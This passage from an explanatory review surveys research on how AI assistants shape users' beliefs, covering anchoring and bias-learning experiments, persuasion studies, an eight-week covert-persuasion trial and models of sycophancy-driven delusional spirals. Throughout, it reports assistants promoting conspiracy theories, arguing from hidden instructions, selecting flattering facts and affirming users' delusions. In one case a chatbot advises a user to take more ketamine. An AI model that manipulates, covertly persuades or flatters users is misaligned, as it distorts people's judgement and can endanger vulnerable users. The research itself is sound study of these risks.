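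In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots moved to the right. They gave their estimate and decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before they saw that answer. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points. Among 120 people who worked with it for 30 trials, the average estimate rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up, 50 people who used only this algorithm overestimated by 5.0 points on average, and their bias grew by about a point per block. People also learned from an accurate algorithm, and the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

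Participants misjudged these influences. They reported that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' study of product summaries, people ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Asking users whether an assistant influenced them is therefore likely to miss some of its influence.

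The third experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. A control group, which saw abstract patterns instead of the generated images, showed no such rise.

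Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but their network never learned from the second group of people, so the face experiment covers one pass around the loop. (The section "How users' feedback shapes the next model" covers systems that do learn from their users.) The face and dot tasks were also artificial, with people given a second or less to look, and the algorithms in the dot experiment followed fixed rules. None of the three experiments involved a conversation. An assistant can explain its answers, which might make an error more convincing or easier to spot.

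It is also unclear how long the learned bias lasts. In the image experiment, it remained when participants returned to the photographs, and in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, a possible effect of early access to the assistant lasted for 20 minutes after that access ended. Neither experiment tested people again days later, and Glickman and Sharot leave the question open.

### First impressions of an assistant

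Early experience can affect how people judge an assistant. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and others in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it and prefer a human. It also cites earlier work by its own researchers, in which good and bad first impressions both affected how much people relied on a system. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) warns that training people on a system's strengths and weaknesses can lead them to use it too little if the weaknesses make a bad first impression.

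People seem to start out trusting conversational assistants. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against an answer the student was unsure of. Students switched to its position 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

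In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Four wrong answers in a row made no difference to students who did not know the answers were wrong. The model had instructions to persuade by any means, including false information, so these rates are probably higher than they would be with an ordinary assistant (see "Whether weeks of conversation change users' opinions").

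These experiments measure the effect of a whole track record, because an assistant that is wrong four times out of four has both a bad start and a bad average. To isolate the first impression, researchers would have to keep the number of errors the same and change only when they occur. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) offers some evidence that people forgive a bad start. Participants watched videos of a robot and placed bets on it. Its perceived reliability fell after failures but rose above the starting level when the videos ended in success. The average for successful endings includes people who saw no failure, so it overstates the recovery. However, 43% of those who saw a failure followed by a success gave the success as their main reason for betting on the robot.

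Recovery requires the person to see the later success, and Ines no longer asks for freight forecasts.

### What reduces the effect

Answering first gives users only limited protection against an assistant's influence. All of Jones and colleagues' students had recorded an answer before the model argued against it, and without feedback about nine in ten gave up an answer they were unsure of. Students were more likely to keep answers they were confident in. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of. Without feedback on earlier questions, students who talked with the model gave up the correct answer in 38% of cases if the model had been right on those questions and 48% if it had been wrong. This difference could be due to chance.

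Feedback reduced that figure to 21% for the assistant that had always been wrong, but the figure was 67% for the one that had always been right. Students had good reason to trust the second assistant, and this made them more vulnerable to its first error. The instructions in the first two experiments warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, but this did not prevent any of these effects.

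Answering first also did not stop people from learning the network's bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, where participants judged every set of faces before seeing its answer. Answering first may keep an assistant from influencing a user's current answer but not later ones.

People who commit early can also miss good advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made urgent medical decisions about blood transfusions and neurosurgery. In roughly a third of the cases, they had answered and moved on before the AI's recommendation appeared. They changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of the 306 decisions that came with correct recommendations. They switched to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation in only two decisions.

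People may also resist advice when they have something to lose. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. Those who received advice had stated a preference beforehand, which may have helped them resist it. People may also already know how generous they want to be.

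The evidence that seeing alternatives helps is stronger when they come from an independent source. In Wang and colleagues' study, customer reviews could displace the impression left by an AI summary. An assistant can also supply the other side of an argument to someone who has already worked alone. When Zhi and colleagues gave participants 30 minutes, the group that got the assistant late wrote less one-sided essays than the group without one, and included about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 people in the late-access group had argued only against the company's offer until the assistant became available, and then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour.

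Asking several AIs is less reliable. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made their own prediction and then received advice from multiple AIs. The paper warns about the pressure to conform when advisers agree. If Ines asked three assistants about the rent and they had learned from similar sources, they could all make the same mistake, and she could take their agreement as confirmation. Recent rents for comparable warehouses would be a better check.

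## Whether weeks of conversation change users' opinions

An assistant can shift a user's judgement without any argument, just by mentioning a figure first, but it can also give reasons and repeat them for months. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Researchers have studied both, mostly in single conversations where paid participants discuss a set topic with a model instructed to change their minds. These conversations often succeed. Covert persuasion had far less effect when a team at Columbia and Yale tried it over eight weeks of everyday use.

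### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and, on average across conditions, moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

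Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model changed people's opinions more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which long conversations did no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that smaller studies had disagreed with theirs, but their sample was large enough to detect a difference of three or four points, which a small study could easily miss.

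Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and none of the methods tested added more than one point. This offers limited reassurance about assistants with memory, because the model did not have months of conversations to draw on and the participant had no history with it. The model had only the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics.

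The amount of information in the conversation mattered more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions, but the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because another model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that models could outdo even elite human persuaders by producing so many claims so quickly, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that this has happened.

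A new model version can also change how persuasive an assistant is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Someone who kept using GPT-4o between those versions could therefore have ended up with a more persuasive assistant without choosing a different one.

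### Persuading people of false things

Political opinions rarely have a correct answer, so those experiments cannot show whether models are better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

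| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Models raised people's belief in a theory about as well as they lowered it, except where the instructions required accuracy. Very large changes were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

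Participants did not seem to notice when a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than those against. Their trust in generative AI also rose more after the arguments for the theories (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after the arguments against them (0.37 points), so their trust became less accurate as it grew.

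Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left its success at debunking them almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it was still somewhat persuasive, because a model can mislead by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

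Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could reverse the increase in false belief. After the first experiment, they told participants that the model had misled them, then had each false claim rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within the same session, and a person who has held a false belief for months, and perhaps acted on it or told friends about it, may be harder to correct.

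### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when people choose what to talk about. Velez and colleagues built an assistant with features such as web search and voice, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting to know the assistant, and could bring over their preferences from another one. Their average trust in it rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

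The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the assistant was supposed to add one or two sentences against the participant's own view of the policy, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

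At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. One of the groups without the hidden instructions then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All the participants then answered the questions again.

After eight weeks, the covert assistant had moved attitudes towards its side by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. For a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, this means support changed by 21 points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the covert argument. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

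After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the topic of basic income, though Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They made these changes in all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even then, only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Only 44% had one in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side, because it often hedged, especially when assigned to oppose the policy.

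Weekly surveys did not show an effect building up over time. The estimated effect on one of the three questions stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations and was never statistically significant. The early surveys could hardly have shown an effect, because most of the group had not encountered the topic by the fifth week. The later surveys were not precise enough to distinguish a slow rise to 0.034 standard deviations from no change.

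### Few occasions or weak effects

The covert assistant could have failed because it rarely had a chance to argue or because its arguments had little effect. The two can be separated with a simple relationship:

effect on the whole group = share of people reached × effect on the people reached

Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one clearly persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the whole-group effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people reached (Velez and colleagues report 0.068). If these people had moved as far as those who had the open conversation, the effect on the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The shortage of occasions therefore accounts for a halving of the effect, and the weaker effect on each person reached accounts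 for the remaining factor of about five.

This calculation assumes that the instructions influenced people only through conversations in which the assistant clearly argued the assigned side. If the hedged mentions also changed some people's opinions, the effect of the clear arguments was even smaller.

The models could change attitudes more than this. In a separate experiment before the launch, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the assistant's two models and 0.82 with the other. Velez and colleagues also tested a hidden instruction during the four introductory weeks, when they paid participants to discuss social media. One version of the assistant argued that social media benefits mental health, while the other gave a balanced account.

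| How people met the argument | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Open conversation about basic income, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Hidden instruction, with people paid to discuss social media | 0.17 |
| Hidden mentions of basic income, people reached who had an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Hidden mentions of basic income, all people reached | 0.07 |

The social media result shows that persuasion with a hidden aim can work when people spend a whole conversation on the topic. The comparison is rough, because the topics and control groups differ. The effect was more likely small because the mentions of basic income were short. Sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. That leaves little room for the many claims that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models persuasive.

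The covert mentions may also have had a smaller measured effect because their influence faded. The open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, whereas most of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by then. The effect was about twice as large among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the previous 24 hours. However, these people also used the assistant differently from the rest, and the estimated effect for them was still well below 0.36.

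The design provides less evidence about the effect of repetition. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to estimate how often the topic would come up. The third with the highest estimates averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views did not change more. This rules out a large effect from each extra conversation, but not a small one. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if each contributed equally to the total effect of 0.034, one more would add only about 0.03, which the test was far too imprecise to detect.

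### How long a change lasts

Opinions can change gradually over months only if new persuasion arrives before the effect of earlier persuasion has gone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In Velez and colleagues' social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

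These rates give an idea of how repeated conversations might add up. Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds a points, and that a fraction r of the accumulated change survives until the next. The total then approaches

a / (1 − r)

With a = 9 and r = 0.4, this is 15 points. Monthly conversations would move the person further than a single conversation, but the change would level off below twice the original effect. Weekly conversations could move them further still, because less of the effect would fade between conversations. But the formula is accurate only if the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, and people may get tired of the subject or run out of arguments they haven't heard.

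Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first to measure how long both effects on attitudes to basic income lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows, therefore, how much of the 0.36 effect remained a month later. If it faded as fast as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would have fallen to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

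### How far the eight-week result applies

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday conversations. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on their platform and immigration in 0.3%, and people's opinions on such issues are usually harder to change. The payments also kept people talking when they might otherwise have stopped.

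Other features of the study could have made persuasion harder. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They had used the assistant for only a month. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to be persuasive, although such training can make them more effective. The people who accepted the invitation were also more politically engaged than most registered voters, and such people tend to hold firmer views.

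Participants also encountered very little persuasion during the eight weeks. On average, people in the covert group had about two conversations that mentioned basic income. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant cannot easily shift opinions by slipping a few remarks into conversations about something else. It did not test what happens when a user keeps returning to one subject and the assistant keeps taking the same side.

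This second situation is closer to Ines's. She brings up warehouses herself because she has to make a decision about one, and the saved note could tilt each answer towards renting. Her assistant would therefore not face the shortage of occasions that halved the effect in the experiment. She would also ask for full answers about costs and contracts, which can contain far more information than a passing remark. But nobody has instructed her assistant to persuade her, and it may change its position as she changes hers (see "When user and assistant reinforce each other's beliefs").

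### Whether users argue back

How much a conversation changes someone's mind also depends on what that person does in it. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments with Jung in which a language model argued against participants' views on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person, and others knew it was an AI.

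Participants who thought they were talking to a person argued back more, and changed their minds less, than those who knew it was an AI. They used more negations and more words like "but" and "however", and gave more reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind but don't expect to change an AI's, so they see little point in arguing with one. Arguing also makes people harder to persuade, because each reply requires them to think of another reason for what they already believe.

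Three variations support this explanation. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer, as Tomaino would predict if the advantage depended on arguing back.

Other experiments have not found this advantage. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a model argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people, some of whom were told it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Belief fell by a similar amount in both groups. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people did not argue significantly more or less when they thought their partner was an AI, though they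 found it less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

The results may differ because the studies compared AI with different kinds of people. The human in Tomaino's experiments was supposedly another participant, whereas Boissin and colleagues' was an expert, and people may be as reluctant to argue with an expert as with an AI. The subject could matter too. Anyone can defend their preferences in a debate about exercise, but most people have no ready answer to the facts a model can cite against a conspiracy theory. Tomaino's mechanism probably matters most for questions of taste and judgement, including many that people ask an assistant at home.

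It might also weaken with experience. Tomaino's participants often described an AI's position as hard-coded, but many models change their position when a user keeps objecting. Someone whose assistant has changed its position several times has learned that it can be persuaded, and might argue with it more. But MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's suggestions for a business case, and the more they objected, the harder it defended its original answer. Users of a model like that could conclude that arguing is pointless.

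In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who often used AI were harder to persuade in either direction, while those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Someone whose trust grows with use could therefore become either easier or harder to persuade. Frequent users may also have been more sceptical before they started using AI. To find out, researchers could have an AI try to persuade the same people at the start and end of a year of use, and count how often they argued back each time.

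### Discounting an assistant that disagrees

People can also resist persuasion by deciding that the assistant is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) led some participants to see a model as politically biased. These participants rated it less persuasive than others did, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the stronger version of the treatment. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots slightly less in general.

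Noticing that an assistant is trying to persuade does little by itself to protect users from being persuaded. After the open conversation about basic income, participants rated the assistant as far more biased and far more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs, by more than one standard deviation on each question, but their views had still moved by 0.36. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that people rated a model that argued against a theory they half believed as more adversarial than one that argued for it, but the two models changed people's minds by about the same amount.

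Unlike customers, who can leave, participants in these experiments had a reason to finish the conversation. The covert group in Velez and colleagues' experiment rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Its members did not send significantly fewer messages while they were being paid, and their trust ratings did not differ detectably from the other groups'.

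If users who disagree with the assistant leave once they are no longer paid, survivorship bias could make the assistant look persuasive, because the remaining users would agree with it more on average than the original users did.

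## When user and assistant reinforce each other's beliefs

Most persuasion experiments assign the assistant a side, but an ordinary assistant's answers can drift towards the user's view. The user may take this agreement as independent confirmation and state the belief more firmly in the next message, which pushes the next answer further in the same direction.

### Who gives way in an argument

Jiang, Guo and colleagues tracked the views of both user and assistant in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They assigned each of 266 US adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. A control group read a fixed statement that opposed their own view and could search the web. The other participants debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to start from the opposite side. For half of these debates, the model also had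 a profile of the participant, including age, occupation, general opinions and a written argument on the topic.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposal before and after the conversation. The researchers also gave the model the whole conversation at the end and had it rate its own agreement. The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

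| Group | Change in participant's rating | Change in assistant's rating | Gap between them, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none | not applicable |
| Standard assistant | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 to 1.71 |
| Personalised assistant | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 to 1.65 |

After adjustment for topic, debating with an assistant changed people's ratings by 0.12 to 0.18 points more than reading the statement did, and neither difference was significant. The assistant's position changed much more, usually from firm opposition to near neutral. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides' positions moved closer together without swapping places. The assistant moved more in 89 of these debates and the participant in 36.

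The initial gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 4, so both sides started near the ends of the scale. The assistant therefore didn't move more simply because it had more room. The participants believed what they said, while the assistant had only been instructed to take its position. A model is probably easier to talk out of an instructed position than one it would take by default.

Personalisation added 0.29 points to the assistant's average movement, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the increase could be due to chance. Six participants with the personalised assistant moved so far that they and the assistant swapped sides, compared with one in the standard group. These numbers are also too small to show that personalisation makes people easier to persuade.

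Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. They also rated the two assistants as about equally sycophantic, near the middle of the scale. A user who does not notice the assistant giving way may treat its later agreement as a second opinion. If Ines argues for renting over twenty messages and the assistant comes to agree, its final answer partly repeats what she told it.

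Jiang and colleagues' participants did not become noticeably more convinced of anything in ten minutes, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion described earlier hardly changed opinions either. In ordinary disagreements, the assistant seems to become more agreeable while the user's views stay much the same. The more worrying cases involve users whose beliefs do change, sometimes drastically.

### The proposed loop in vulnerable users

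In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with his case.

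The press calls such episodes "AI psychosis". A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur with symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised thought. Many reported cases involve delusions without a confirmed diagnosis of psychosis, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-related delusions".

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which a user and an assistant can reinforce each other's beliefs. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Suppose a user tells the assistant they suspect their colleagues are leaving them out. The assistant treats the suspicion as reasonable and perhaps adds a detail that fits it. People tend to give more weight to information that supports what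 they already think, so the user becomes surer and writes a more definite message. The assistant's next answer then builds on that message, which is now part of the context.

As the suspicion grows, the user may also come to see the assistant as a companion who understands them, which gives them less reason to doubt what it writes. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in people with certain vulnerabilities. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs from very little evidence. Isolated people may use an assistant more and have fewer friends who would question an odd idea. People with social anxiety may prefer talking to something that cannot reject them.

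Dohnány and colleagues tested whether the loop could occur at all by simulating 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and the other the assistant. The simulated user's team had not invited them to lunch. The user's instructions set how paranoid they were at the start, and the assistant's instructions ranged from feeding paranoia to asking open questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, with coefficients of 0.45 from user to assistant and 0.37 from assistant to user. Because a language model played both parts, the simulation shows how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoid text, but not how a person would.

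### How a rational user can end up wrong

Dohnány and colleagues' account relies on human biases. Chandra and colleagues asked whether a user without any biases would be safe. They modeled the user as an ideal Bayesian, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

The user wants to know which of two claims is true, H = 0 or H = 1. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
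2. The assistant privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever report most supports the opinion just stated, even if it has to make the fact up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates.

The update rule is

p_new(H) ∝ p_old(H) × Σ_D p′(report | D) × p(D | H)

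where D stands for the possible pairs of facts and p′ is the user's own idea of how the assistant chooses its report. The naive user assumes that it always picks at random. The rule then reduces to

new odds = old odds × P(fact | H = 0) / P(fact | H = 1)

Ines starts out undecided about whether renting or buying a warehouse is cheaper for her firm. Buying is in fact cheaper. In Chandra and colleagues' settings, each fact favours the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. A fact that favours renting therefore multiplies her odds that renting is cheaper by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5.

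| Reports for renting, minus reports for buying | Odds on renting | Ines's belief in renting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 | 99% |

At 50%, she is as likely to argue for buying as for renting. At 88%, she argues for renting in nearly nine rounds out of ten, and a fully sycophantic assistant supplies a supporting fact each time. This creates a loop because her opinion influences the evidence she receives. If she had happened to argue for buying at the start, the same process would probably have led her to the truth.

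Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial assistant, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even sycophancy in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. An assistant that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage, so flattery adds to the harm of the false statements.

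### Why true statements can be enough

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, preventing the assistant from inventing facts. Their version reported only true facts but still picked whichever suited the user best. It still misled users, though less often.

In Ines's example, buying is cheaper, so a randomly chosen fact favours renting only 40% of the time. But the assistant has two facts to choose from, and the chance that at least one favours renting is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%, so that is how often she hears a true fact in favour of renting when she argues for it. She believes the facts reach her at random, so she would expect 40% if buying were cheaper and 60% if renting were. The facts she hears are all true, but together they look like evidence that renting is cheaper.

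Restricting the assistant to true facts still helps, because the supply is uneven. When she argues for buying, the assistant can find a supporting fact 84% of the time. If p is her belief in renting, the average pull is towards renting only when

p × (0.64 − 0.36) > (1 − p) × (0.84 − 0.16)

which works out as p above about 71%. Below that level an assistant that always picks the most agreeable true fact tends to bring her back to the truth, and above it she tends to drift further away. Someone who is merely curious about a false idea is much safer with such an assistant than someone who already half believes it.

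Warning users about sycophancy also helps. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and estimates how often it is, while also learning about the question itself. This user became certain of something false far less often. Very sycophantic assistants misled such users less than moderately sycophantic ones, because constant agreement is easy to detect. But moderately sycophantic assistants still produced false certainty more often than impartial ones. Assistants that selected true facts misled these users more than assistants that made facts up, apparently because selection is harder to detect. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

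The result shows that careful reasoning is not a complete defence, but not how often people go wrong, since the researchers chose the settings for convenience. The simulated user hears from nobody but the assistant, while Ines could ask an estate agent. The simulated user also starts by giving the false claim a 50% chance, and hardly anyone thinks it that likely that they live in a false universe, so the model is better at explaining how a suspicion grows than where it comes from. In the simulations, starting with more belief in the true claim lowered the rate of false certainty.

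*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports one step of the argument with an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers were even. Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points among participants whose feedback confirmed the rule they had in mind, and fell by 20.6 points among those whose feedback contradicted it. Sycophantic feedback also made people less likely to find the real rule. An ordinary GPT model that was not told to flatter raised confidence by 5.4 points, which was statistically equivalent to the effect of the deliberately confirming version. People evidently can become surer of a wrong idea because an assistant keeps supplying examples that fit it, though a number puzzle has little emotional weight.

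### What 19 chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from an assistant. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or assistant might write and used Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message.

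All 19 users wrote as though the assistant were sentient, and in all but one of the logs the assistant wrote as though it had feelings or consciousness. About half of the logs contained home-made scientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. The assistant attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. Moore and colleagues classed more than 70% of its messages as sycophantic, but this includes messages that only summarise what the user has just written, which many harmless conversations would also contain.

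Some patterns look like reinforcement. After a user expressed romantic interest, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could keep people talking or could result from long involvement. Counting how often one message follows another cannot distinguish between these explanations, or between the assistant's effect on the user and what the user would have said anyway.

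### Four pathways of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to make that separation with a statistical model of 390,447 messages from the same 19 people. They gave each message a single label for whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible and was not joking or telling a story. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the assistants' were delusional.

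With H for the human and C for the chatbot, the model predicts each new message from the earlier ones:

log-odds( user's message is delusional ) = α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH

log-odds( assistant's message is delusional ) = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

Each z is a running total of past influence along one pathway, and CH, for example, runs from the chatbot to the human. β is the strength of the pathway, and α sets how likely a delusional message is without any recent influence. The running total changes at every turn of whoever is on the receiving end:

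z_new = e^(−λ) × ( z_old + u )

Here u is the number of new delusional messages from the source. Each message adds to the total, and its influence decays exponentially at rate λ, halving every ln(2)/λ turns. Influence accumulates when delusional messages arrive faster than the old influence fades.

| Pathway | Strength β | Decay λ | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
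| User to assistant | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Assistant to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Assistant to own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a large and immediate effect, multiplying the odds that the assistant's next reply is delusional by about 3.5. This comes from a contribution to the log-odds of 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or 1.25. A delusional reply from the assistant multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7.

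The user's influence fades faster, however, so the assistant's influence on the user eventually exceeds it. After n turns, the two are equal when

5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n)

n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

From the third turn on, the assistant's remaining influence on the user is larger than the user's remaining influence on the assistant. Both are small by then, since each raises the odds by only about 18% at the crossover. The total effect of a single message over all later turns, β / (e^λ − 1), is still larger for the user's influence on the assistant (1.6) than for the reverse (0.9). The assistant's average contribution in the logs was nevertheless somewhat higher, because it wrote more than twice as many delusional messages. The uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap, so we can't tell from these data which side influenced the other more.

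### How the assistant keeps a delusion going

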